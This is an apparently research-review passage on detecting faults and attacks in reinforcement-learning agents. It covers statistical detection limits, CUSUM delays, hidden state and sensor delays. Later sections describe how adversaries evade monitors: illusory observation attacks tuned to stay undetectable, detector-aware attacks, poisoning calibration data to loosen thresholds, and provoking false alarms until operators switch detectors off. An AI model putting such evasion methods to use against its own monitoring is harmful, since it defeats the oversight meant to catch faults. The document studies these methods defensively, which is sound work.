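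They distinguish such blind spots from the failures of trained models. Generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Some researchers had suggested that this was correct, because even a perfect model could give high density to images that almost never occur. Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error instead, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, even with unlimited samples. Mittag and colleagues caution that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalous inputs too well. A better model could fix either failure.

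### Small changes

A change in the dynamics can also be too small to detect reliably. Let p(x) be the probability density of a complete flight record x under nominal conditions, q(x) its density with a fault, and a(x) the probability that the detector raises an alarm on that record. Counting both rates per flight,

TPR − FPR = ∫ a(x)(q(x) − p(x)) dx.

Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, the integral is largest when the detector always raises an alarm where q exceeds p and never does elsewhere. Therefore

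TPR − FPR ≤ ∫ max(q(x) − p(x), 0) dx = TV(P, Q).

The right side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The limit applies to every detector that uses the record, even one that knows both distributions exactly.

Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural:

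TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL[Q || P] / 2).

The divergence of a whole flight is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps. The policy's choices add nothing to this sum if the policy is the same with and without the fault. If a fault adds 0.001 nats per step, the total over 100 steps is 0.1, and the total variation distance is at most √0.05, or about 0.224. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of nominal flights can therefore catch at most about 27% of faulty ones.

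For the lander, with a gain in speed of 0.02 per step and a standard deviation of 0.002, a divergence of 0.001 nats corresponds to an increase in gravity of about 0.45%. Pinsker's inequality is loose, so the best possible detector does worse than the limit. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between steps, the figures at a 5% false positive rate are:

| Steps observed | Upper limit from Pinsker's inequality | Best possible true positive rate |
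|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 12% |
| 500 | 55% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 41% |
| 5,000 | no limit | 94% |

A longer record makes even this tiny change detectable if the nominal dynamics are known precisely enough. Doubling gravity produces a divergence of 50 nats per step, so one step is enough to detect it.

A large change confined to rare states can be as hard to detect as a small change in every state. If a fault affects only states that 2% of flights reach, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most two percentage points, however severe the fault is. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that an agent may not encounter a change right away, and that the effects may appear only after several actions.

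### Detection delay and time between false alarms

A detector that runs continuously can wait for more evidence. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how long it has to wait.

Let γ be the average run length, the mean number of steps until the first false alarm, and D the divergence per step between faulty and nominal observations. For independent observations, Lorden's bound is

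delay ≥ (ln γ / D)(1 + o(1)) as γ → ∞,

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. The delay is a worst-case average, which assumes that the change comes at the least favorable moment and after the least favorable observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation: each faulty step supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln γ nats before it can stop.

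CUSUM reaches this bound for large γ if it sums the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is with and without the fault. The table applies this to a lander that takes ten steps a second and is allowed one false alarm a day, so γ = 864,000. The last column gives an estimate of CUSUM's delay that treats its running total as a continuous random process.

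| Increase in gravity | Divergence per step | ln γ / D | CUSUM's estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 27 steps | 24 steps |
| 1% | 0.005 nats | 2,700 steps | 1,500 steps |
| 0.45% | 0.001 nats | 13,700 steps | 5,800 steps |

CUSUM appears to detect changes faster than the bound allows because the bound is exact only in the limit of very long times between false alarms. For small changes, even a day between false alarms is too short, so ln γ / D is much larger than the necessary delay.

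The formula is still useful for showing how much reducing false alarms delays detection. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3/D steps to the delay, which is five steps for the 10% change but 2,300 steps, or nearly four minutes, for the smallest change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a change at step 500 that shifts the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, as the 1% increase in gravity does. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change after 60 steps. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it caused a false alarm at step 112.

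Computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing how the fault changes the observations, and operators rarely know this. For bounded observations, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that a detector without this knowledge can still have a delay that grows only with ln γ. The guaranteed limit on the delay is larger for smaller shifts in the average, and halving the shift roughly quadruples it.

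Uncertainty about nominal behavior also lengthens the delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers the case where the engineer knows only that the nominal distribution belongs to some class. It replaces D in the bound with the divergence from the closest member of that class. Suppose stronger gravity raises the lander's gain in speed to 0.024. If the nominal gain is exactly 0.02, each step supplies 2 nats of evidence. In a rarely visited state where the nominal gain could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.022, each step supplies only 0.5 nats, and the delay quadruples. If the nominal gain could be as high as 0.024, the evidence falls to zero and waiting doesn't help. The two-simulator case is an extreme version of this.

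### Harmful behavior under normal dynamics

A transition detector checks how the environment responds to the agent's actions, not whether those actions are good. Suppose a lander trains with its pad always in the middle of the area and learns to fly to the middle instead of to the pad. If someone then moves the pad, the lander touches down gently in the wrong place. Gravity, engines and sensors all work as before, so a detector with a perfect dynamics model is no more likely to raise an alarm than on a successful flight.

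Unsafe habits are hard to detect when they are part of the training data. If a robot arm swung close to a worker's head in every recorded cycle, the detector treats that movement as normal. Later cycles have the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the total variation distance between them is zero and the detector's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. A density score may flag a safer, wider swing because it is rare. Kweider and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fitting their autoencoder only to safe sequences, but this requires someone to define and record harm first.

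A density or distance score can still trigger an alarm if an agent pursues a wrong goal through unfamiliar states. That alarm counts as false here, although it would be useful to an operator. Switching to prediction error to reduce false alarms in unfamiliar states also removes this accidental warning.

Reward can serve as an additional signal, but Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that the agent may be unable to recover by the time reward drops, and that the drop may be traced to the wrong cause. If the reward is flawed, it may not drop at all. Direct measurements of the outcome, such as the distance to the nearest person, the force of a touchdown or the craft's position relative to the pad, are more useful. An engineer also has to decide which values are unacceptable, because nominal flights don't show which ones are.

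### Hidden state

A one-step model can miss a fault that produces ordinary transitions in an abnormal order. For example, the lander's eight state variables leave out the wind. Suppose the wind pushes the craft sideways by 0.01 at every step, to the left in half of all flights and to the right in the others. A one-step model without wind as an input learns that both outcomes are equally likely. If a faulty thruster then pushes the craft by the same amount but alternates between left and right at each step, the model can't detect the fault because each transition looks ordinary, even though no nominal flight contains such a sequence.

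A model with a memory of earlier steps could detect the fault at the second step, because the wind never changes direction during a flight. Zollicoffer and colleagues use a world model with this kind of memory. A wind gauge would help more, because it could reveal a push in the wrong direction immediately. It would also reduce the apparent randomness that causes false alarms in gusty states.

Even a monitor with memory can't detect a hidden condition that hasn't yet affected the data it records. A crack in a landing leg may not alter the craft's motion until the leg breaks. Detecting the crack earlier requires another sensor, such as a strain gauge on the leg.

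Sensor faults can also hide part of the state. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that detectors based on prediction error are unlikely to catch disturbances that persist over time but hardly affect single transitions. Their test environments include noise of the form

Y_t = 0.95·Y_(t−1) + ε_t,

where Y_t is the error in a sensor reading, ε_t is fresh random noise and 0.95 is a value they use for illustration. Compared with using ε_t alone, the typical error in a reading is 3.2 times as large. The change in the error from one step to the next, however, is 28% smaller.

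If a one-step model predicts the next reading by adding the expected motion to the latest one, its errors reflect only unexpected changes between readings. These errors can therefore shrink while the sensor becomes much less accurate. A constant offset is the extreme case. It causes one large error when it begins and none afterward, as long as the expected motion doesn't depend on the reading. A longer window of readings can reveal correlated noise, but a second sensor that independently measures the same quantity is a more reliable way to detect a constant offset.

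### Delayed observations

Transition monitoring can miss a delay in sensor readings. If every reading arrives three steps late, the record pairs the current action with a movement caused by the action three steps earlier. When the two actions are the same, the recorded transition is identical to a nominal one. A lander that switches its main engine on or off every twenty steps would produce mismatched transitions on only three of every twenty steps, and during a long coast with the engines off it would produce none. A detector that uses only states may find no mismatch at all, because a delayed sequence of states can be a nominal sequence shifted in time.

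This helps explain why delayed observations were among the hardest faults to detect in OOD-RL-Bench. A detector with a record of past actions can check whether the movement fits an earlier action better than the current one, but only when the actions vary. If the sensor's clock and the controller's agree, time stamps from the sensor would let the detector measure the delay directly, even while the lander coasts.

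### Commands that the machine does not carry out

The action in a record is usually the command the policy sent, which may differ from what the machine did. Suppose the lander's main engine fails to respond to 10% of commands in nominal flight, and a fault raises this to 30%. If the records contain only the commands, the model learns that a command sometimes has no effect. PEDM's score for each failed command would then stay low, because some of its samples would predict no thrust.

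A detector that raises an alarm on every ignored command would have a per-command true positive rate of 30% and false positive rate of 10%. No rule that judges each command separately can catch more at that false positive rate. Counting ignored commands over time works much better, because each command supplies about 0.15 nats of evidence, which adds up to 15 nats over a hundred commands. The record therefore contains enough evidence to detect this fault, but one-step detectors can't combine it across commands.

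Other differences between commands and executed actions leave no evidence in the transitions. For example, a low-level controller may compensate for a weakening engine by opening the fuel valve further, which keeps the thrust as commanded. The transitions remain normal until the valve is fully open and the thrust drops. Sensors for valve position and fuel flow would reveal the problem earlier.

Recording the executed action also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If the lander rises less than predicted after a command to fire the main engine, the cause may be a weak engine or stronger gravity, and a single transition fits both explanations. A low reading from a thrust sensor would suggest that the engine is at fault. If thrust is normal, the problem is more likely in the environment or in the sensors that measure the lander's movement.

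## How does an adversary change the false-alarm problem?

An adversary, meaning someone who interferes with the agent on purpose, can take the detector into account, whereas a worn engine behaves the same way whether or not a detector is running. Some adversaries exploit missed detections by trying to do damage without setting off an alarm. Others may exploit false alarms by trying to set off so many that the machine keeps stopping or its operator stops responding.

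### What an adversary can influence

| Target | Example for the lander | Should the transition score rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | False speed readings | Yes, if the readings don't fit together under the ordinary dynamics |
| Dynamics | A sabotaged engine | Yes, if the change is large compared with the noise |
| Another agent | A second craft flying in the lander's way | Perhaps, if it brings about unfamiliar states or movements |
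| The detector's data | False flight records used for fitting or calibration | No, because the transitions in service are ordinary and the damage is to the model or threshold |

*Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that several earlier detection methods require the agent to know the state of its environment perfectly. False observations undermine this assumption because the agent knows the state only through its sensors, which the adversary has attacked.

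The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to the harm an attack does, because policy networks can react strongly to small changes in their input. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022), small changes to the sensor readings of a simulated two-legged walker cut its reward from about 4,000 to slightly below zero. A threshold high enough to ignore harmless errors of that size would also ignore the attack, at least until the robot started to fall.

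### Tests with false observations

An early detector avoided this problem by comparing actions instead of images. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of a video game from earlier frames and actions. Their detector gives the policy both the predicted frame x̂_t and the observed frame x_t, and compares the probabilities that the policy π assigns to each action:

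D = Σ_a |π(a | x̂_t) − π(a | x_t)|.

The detector raises an alarm when its score, D, exceeds a threshold. If the network predicts the background badly but the policy would still choose the same action, D stays low. This should prevent some false alarms in unfamiliar states, but not where a small error in the predicted frame changes the policy's choice.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games, with attacks on half the steps. It compared favorably with three detectors that examine one image at a time. They report precision and the share of attacks caught, but no false positive rate, and they count an attack as a positive only if it changed the agent's action. The precision would also be much lower if attacks were rare.

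The attacker in these tests knew the policy's parameters but did not know about the detector. Lin and colleagues call defending against an attacker who knows about the detector an open problem. They expected the detector's use of several past frames to help, because an attacker would have to interfere for longer to mislead the frame predictor, which would make the attack easier to notice.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single detector for random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states. The detector groups the recorded states by the action the policy chose, fits a Gaussian distribution to each group and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new state to these groups. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) presents a later version, called MDX, and adds conformal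 calibration, classical control tasks and driving scenarios.

MDX scores states rather than transitions, so a harmless but rarely visited state can look much like a manipulated one. The framework treats both as abnormal, so some alarms it counts as correct are false by the definition used here.

The 2021 version reports accuracy on six Atari games, using test sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal states. As in the door experiment, accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so 90% accuracy on such a set could mean a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. The attacks in those tests targeted the policy and were not designed to evade the detector.

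#### An attacker who knows about the detector

Xiong and colleagues went further and tested such an attacker. Their detector, an autoencoder with a memory, learns to reconstruct sequences of observations from unattacked runs. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error in any reading exceeds a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then replaces the suspicious observation with an estimate of the true one.

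The experiments used five simulated robots with two policies each. In runs without an attack, the detector's accuracy was at least 95% for every policy, so false alarms occurred on at most 5% of steps. These alarms did limited damage because the robot kept acting on the denoised observation instead of shutting down. With the defense running, the policies kept between 91% and 100% of their usual reward.

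False alarms may be more common during an attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the detector caught every altered step under one kind of attack, but its F1 score was only 0.82, which means roughly three in ten alarms were false. Whether the false positive rate was higher than in unattacked runs depends on how many steps the attacker altered. If the attacker altered one step in ten, the rate on the unaltered steps was about 5%, and if the attacker altered half, it was about 44%. A higher rate would be unsurprising, because an attack can leave the robot off balance in a rarely visited state, where even accurate readings look unusual.

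An agent could still score poorly when the detector caught nearly every altered observation. The four-legged robot Ant, using one of its two policies, earned 5,538 points with the defense running and no attack, but only 1,042 under the most damaging of the four attacks. The detector missed less than 4% of the observations altered by that attack, so most of the loss probably came from errors in the denoised observations.

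When the attacker could access the detector and the denoiser, the reward fell further in 16 of 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, by up to 28%. It rose in most of the others, once by 63%. Xiong and colleagues explain that it is hard to mislead the policy and the detector at once. But an attacker who knows about the defense can still use the original attack, so extra knowledge should never make the best attack weaker. The rises suggest that the informed attacks were far from the strongest possible, so the 28% is better read as a minimum. The main results give only the change in reward, not how often the detector missed these attacks.

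### When an attack leaves an ordinary record

How well could any detector do against a skilled attacker? Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, answer this with a definition of statistical detectability. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does in an unattacked episode, and ρ_ν the same distribution under an attack ν on its observations. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much damage as possible while satisfying

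KL[ρ || ρ_ν] ≤ ε.

An attack is called perfect when ε = 0, meaning the readings the agent receives have the same distribution as in an ordinary run. The true states can still differ greatly, because the definition covers only the readings.

Their smallest example is a task with two starting states, which occur with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and then chooses one of two actions. If an attacker always reports the wrong state, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees the rarer state in two thirds of episodes, which becomes noticeable after enough episodes. An attacker who keeps the reported frequencies at 1/3 and 2/3 can still lower the reward to 1/6, and no detector that relies on those reports can detect the attack.

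For larger ε, the definition limits the true positive rate t that any detector can reach with a false positive rate f, where both rates count whole episodes:

f ln(f/t) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − t)) ≤ ε.

This is a relative of the total variation bound for small faults, but it now describes a limit that the attacker chooses. It gives the following figures:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate if f = 3% | Highest possible true positive rate if f = 10% |
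|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 28% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |

Accepting more false alarms therefore does little to improve detection of a well-hidden attack. More data can help if ε is above zero, but not against a perfect illusory attack, where ε is zero. For example, if the attacker interferes with a hundred independent episodes at ε = 0.01 each, the total divergence is 1, and a detector that judges all hundred together is subject to the limit in the last row.

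Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The agent used PEDM, Haider and colleagues' ensemble detector, with a CUSUM rule tuned to a 3% false positive rate. The detector classified whole episodes as attacked or not, so the 3% presumably refers to episodes. It caught nearly all conventional attacks but few illusory ones.

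This is a harder test than those of Lin and MDX, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each environment. It shows that, at the same false positive rate, a detector can do very well against attackers who ignore it but poorly against one who takes it into account. The result for attacks with ε above zero depends partly on the choice of PEDM as the detector. A better detector might catch more of those attacks, but no detector that uses the same observations can detect the perfect ones.

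Attacks constrained to stay hidden reduced the agent's reward less than conventional attacks did, as long as nobody acted on the alarms. The ranking reversed when Franzmeyer and colleagues counted no damage in any episode with an alarm. That scoring assumes that an alarm always prevents the damage, and it includes no penalty for unattacked episodes that the same detector would interrupt.

People did no better in a small study. Ten participants watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They reliably recognized conventional attacks, but judged illusory attacks unsuspicious almost as often as unattacked runs. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

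Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough and recommend protecting the observation channel. The limit applies only to observations the attacker controls, so a sensor the attacker can't reach can still reveal what the compromised observations hide. They also assume that a deployed agent can't rely on a reward signal. A trustworthy measurement of the outcome would weaken that assumption.

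### Opponents that follow the rules

An adversary may not need to tamper with the sensors or the physics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between two simulated robots. They trained one robot to beat a fixed opponent that had already learned to play well. The attacking robot could only move its own body, as the rules allowed. In one contest, it had to stop a runner from crossing a line. It learned to lie on the ground in odd positions instead of blocking the way, and the runner often fell over without being touched.

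The victim's network activity against these opponents also differed from its activity in ordinary matches. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim performed much better against them. The attack therefore worked largely through the victim's observations, even though these were not falsified.

Whether the dynamics changed depends on where one draws the boundary of the environment. Let b be the opponent's action and μ the rule by which it chooses. If the victim's records leave out b, its dynamics are

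P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

A new opponent changes μ, and therefore the left side, but not the physics on the right. A detector that records the opponent's actions can predict the movements of both robots and may give each transition a low score, while a detector that doesn't record them may give the same transitions a high score. A density score would probably rise in either case, because the victim seldom met an opponent lying on the ground.

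Under the convention used so far, an alarm here is true because someone is attacking. If an honest but clumsy opponent fell over in exactly the same way, the transitions would be identical, but the alarm would be false because the physics is normal and no one is attacking. No transition detector can get both cases right, because the record doesn't contain the opponent's intention. Prashant and colleagues count rarely visited states as out-of-distribution, so both alarms are correct by their definition, which may be more useful for a victim about to fall over.

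Gleave and colleagues examined the victim's network activity rather than transition scores. Their study therefore supports the claim that a rule-abiding opponent can push a victim into unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show how often a transition detector would flag them or how many ordinary opponents would trigger it.

### Loose and strict thresholds

An engineer may raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms in harmless unfamiliar states, but an attacker can then cause larger prediction errors without triggering an alarm. Suppose the noise in the prediction error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In a harmless, rarely visited state, the model's prediction is wrong by 3σ. In a familiar state, an attacker shifts the error by 4σ or 2σ. The table gives the share of steps that trigger an alarm.

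| Threshold | Harmless rare state | Shift of 4σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58σ | 66% | 92% | 28% |
| 4σ | 16% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 5.33σ | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |

The first threshold gives 1% false alarms in familiar states. The last threshold brings the rare state down to 1% too, but it makes lasting shifts slower to detect. If the noise is independent from step to step, a lasting shift of 2σ would go unnoticed for about 2,300 steps on average, compared with 3.5 steps at the first threshold. CUSUM would catch such a shift sooner, but with more false alarms during long, harmless stays in unfamiliar states.

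More selective remedies tolerate larger errors only in the states that need it. A detector that divides errors by the model's uncertainty stays strict during an ordinary descent and becomes lenient during a fast one. This is safe enough against accidental faults, which aren't timed to coincide with fast descents. But an adversary who can influence where the lander goes, for instance by flying in its way, could make it spend more time where the detector is least sensitive. High uncertainty should therefore make the controller more cautious even when the scaled error is low.

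A strict threshold, by contrast, can let an adversary trigger alarms deliberately. If 66% of steps in some harmless state raise an alarm, an adversary who can cause that state can stop the machine without damaging anything. These alarms count as true under the convention used here because an attack is under way, but to the operator they are false alarms, since an engineer who inspects the lander will find nothing wrong with it.

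Suppose an operator has time to investigate five alarms a day. If an adversary triggers 20 alarms, an engine fault triggers one more, and all 21 look alike, the operator has a 5 in 21 chance, or about 24%, of checking the one caused by the fault. After a few such days, the operator may well raise the threshold or switch the detector off, which also helps an adversary who wants to go unnoticed later.

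Evidence that attackers can provoke alarms comes from network intrusion detection rather than reinforcement learning. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) showed that crafted traffic could trigger false alarms in Snort, a program that compares network traffic with patterns of known attacks. This shows that the tactic is realistic, but it is weak evidence of how easily the tactic would work on a robot, because Snort's fixed patterns differ from a learned model of an agent's transitions. Lin, Xiong, Franzmeyer and their colleagues all modeled attackers who want to reduce the agent's reward and would be hindered by an alarm.

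How much an adversary gains by inducing an alarm depends on the response to it. If every alarm shuts the machine down, the adversary can force a shutdown by inducing one. The denoiser of Xiong and colleagues is a milder first response, since unneeded interventions reduced their robots' reward by at most 9%. An engineer could reserve the shutdown for cases in which a second, independent sensor confirms the problem, but the delay is a drawback when the fault is real and there is little time to act.

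### Contaminated fitting and calibration data

An adversary with access to the flight records can change the detector before it goes into service. A detector that keeps updating its model after that remains open to such changes for as long as it runs.

Consider a threshold set to flag the highest share α of the calibration scores, and suppose a share c of the records is false. If the false records all score higher than the genuine ones, and c is less than α, the false positive rate on genuine nominal steps becomes

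(α − c) / (1 − c).

If they all score below the threshold, it becomes

α / (1 − c).

With α = 1%, an adversary can reduce the false positive rate to about 0.1% by adding false high-scoring records until they make up 0.9% of the data set. If they make up 1%, one of them sets the threshold, which can then be high enough to hide almost any fault. To double the false positive rate by adding low-scoring records, the adversary has to make half the data set false. Deleting the highest-scoring 4% of the genuine records is more effective, because a 1% threshold then flags about 5% of nominal steps.

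A drop in false alarms after recalibration is therefore worth investigating, even if it looks like an improvement. The figures also apply to honest mistakes. An engineer who removes "outliers" from the calibration data may delete the rare but harmless states that the threshold was meant to allow for.

Contamination can also distort the fitted model. In the earlier example, the lander's speed averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a descent at 1.0 has a Mahalanobis score of 25. If 2% of the records contain a false speed of 2.0, the average rises to 0.53 and the standard deviation to 0.23. The same descent then scores only about 4, so a detector with a threshold of 9 would no longer flag it.

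The Robust Mahalanobis Distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defends against this kind of contamination. Robust estimates of this sort typically take the center and spread from the most tightly grouped part of the data, so a few extreme records have little influence. In the example, the descent's score would return to about 25. But the method can't distinguish false records from genuine, unusual ones. If the 2% were real fast descents that the engineer had recorded to prevent false alarms, the robust estimate would largely exclude them too, and harmless fast descents would keep setting off the alarm.

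The better-known evidence on contaminated data comes from intrusion detection. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns a network's normal traffic pattern. They found that an attacker who adds misleading traffic while the detector is learning can greatly improve the chance that a later attack goes unnoticed, and that a robust version of the detector reduces this effect. The risk to a transition detector may be smaller, because an engineer usually records a robot's calibration flights under supervision, whereas network traffic comes from many outside parties. The risk grows if the engineer recalibrates on data collected in service, when an adversary may already be present.

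Statistical methods can't always distinguish planted records from rare genuine ones, so it matters where the data came from. An engineer can keep a protected set of flights from a supervised period and compare every new threshold with the one calculated from those flights. The engineer can also limit how many calibration scores a single flight contributes, so that an adversary would have to tamper with many flights to move the threshold far.
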